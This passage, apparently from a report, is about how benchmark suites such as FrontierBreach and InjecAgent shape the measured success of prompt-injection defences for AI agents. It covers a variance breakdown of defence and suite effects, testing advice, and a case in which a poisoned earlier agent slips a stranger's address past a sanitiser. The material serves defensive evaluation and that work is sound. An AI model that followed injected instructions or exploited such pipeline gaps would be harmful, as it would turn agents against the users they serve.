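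The security company PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name) built *FrontierBreach* by adding attacks to professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval. The suite checks results with fixed rules instead of a language model. PromptArmor says that other suites use attacks that no longer work on leading models, and it presents its own suite's high success rates as an advantage. Choosing attacks that work is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it raises the measured success rate, while training a model on the test's attacker lowers it. Neither rate estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

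### Separating the defence from the suite

The four-suite comparison gives a rough estimate of how much the suite contributes. The researchers tried all four defences on three of the suites, which gives 12 reductions from the undefended rate, ranging from 6% to 100%. In an analysis of variance, about 69% of the variation in these reductions comes from differences between the defences' averages and 5% from differences between the suites' averages. The remaining 26% comes from chance and from particular combinations of defence and suite, such as the unusually good result for repeating the task on InjecAgent.

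By this measure, the prevention rate depends more on the defence than on the suite, and the suite matters mainly because it raises some defences' rates relative to others', so subtracting a fixed amount for an "easy" suite would not correct the results. The shares apply only to these defences and suites with GPT-4o, and another selection could give very different shares.

A tester can do better by changing one thing at a time. Five causes account for most of the differences between published rates.

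| Cause | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Attack mix | Report each goal and entry point separately, then recalculate the total with other weights |
| Attack strength | Run a fixed attack and an adaptive one, giving the adaptive attacker the same budget against every defence |
| Scoring rule | Save the records of all runs and score them under at least two rules |
| Model | Repeat the test on one model that is easy to attack and one that is not |
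| Baseline | Run every attack without the defence and publish both rates |

Rescoring takes the least work of these because it needs no new runs. The effects of the model and the baseline overlap, since a model that already resists most attacks leaves a defence little to prevent. Testers should also include attacks from a source that the defence's designers have not seen, and count the distinct attack techniques in the suite as well as the attack texts.

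Comparing a proposed defence with two dummy defences would help to show how much of its score comes from the test suite. One dummy is a filter built from the suite's own attack phrases, like the rule-based filter in the 55-attack study. If it does as well as the proposed defence, the suite is too easy to show that the proposed defence is better. The other is a language model that rewrites each tool result without being told to look for injections. Any attacks it stops fail because of the rewording, so the difference between its score and a sanitiser's would show how much the sanitiser gains from recognising an attack.

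For a poisoned chain, the tester would also have to put the defence at each handoff. The sanitiser filters a tool result by comparing it with the user's task, so it works only if that task is trustworthy. In a pipeline, an earlier agent may have corrupted the task. If the library's summariser had added the stranger's address to the sender's instructions, a sanitiser protecting the sender would leave the address in place as part of the task. None of the four suites could reveal this weakness, because each tests a single agent.
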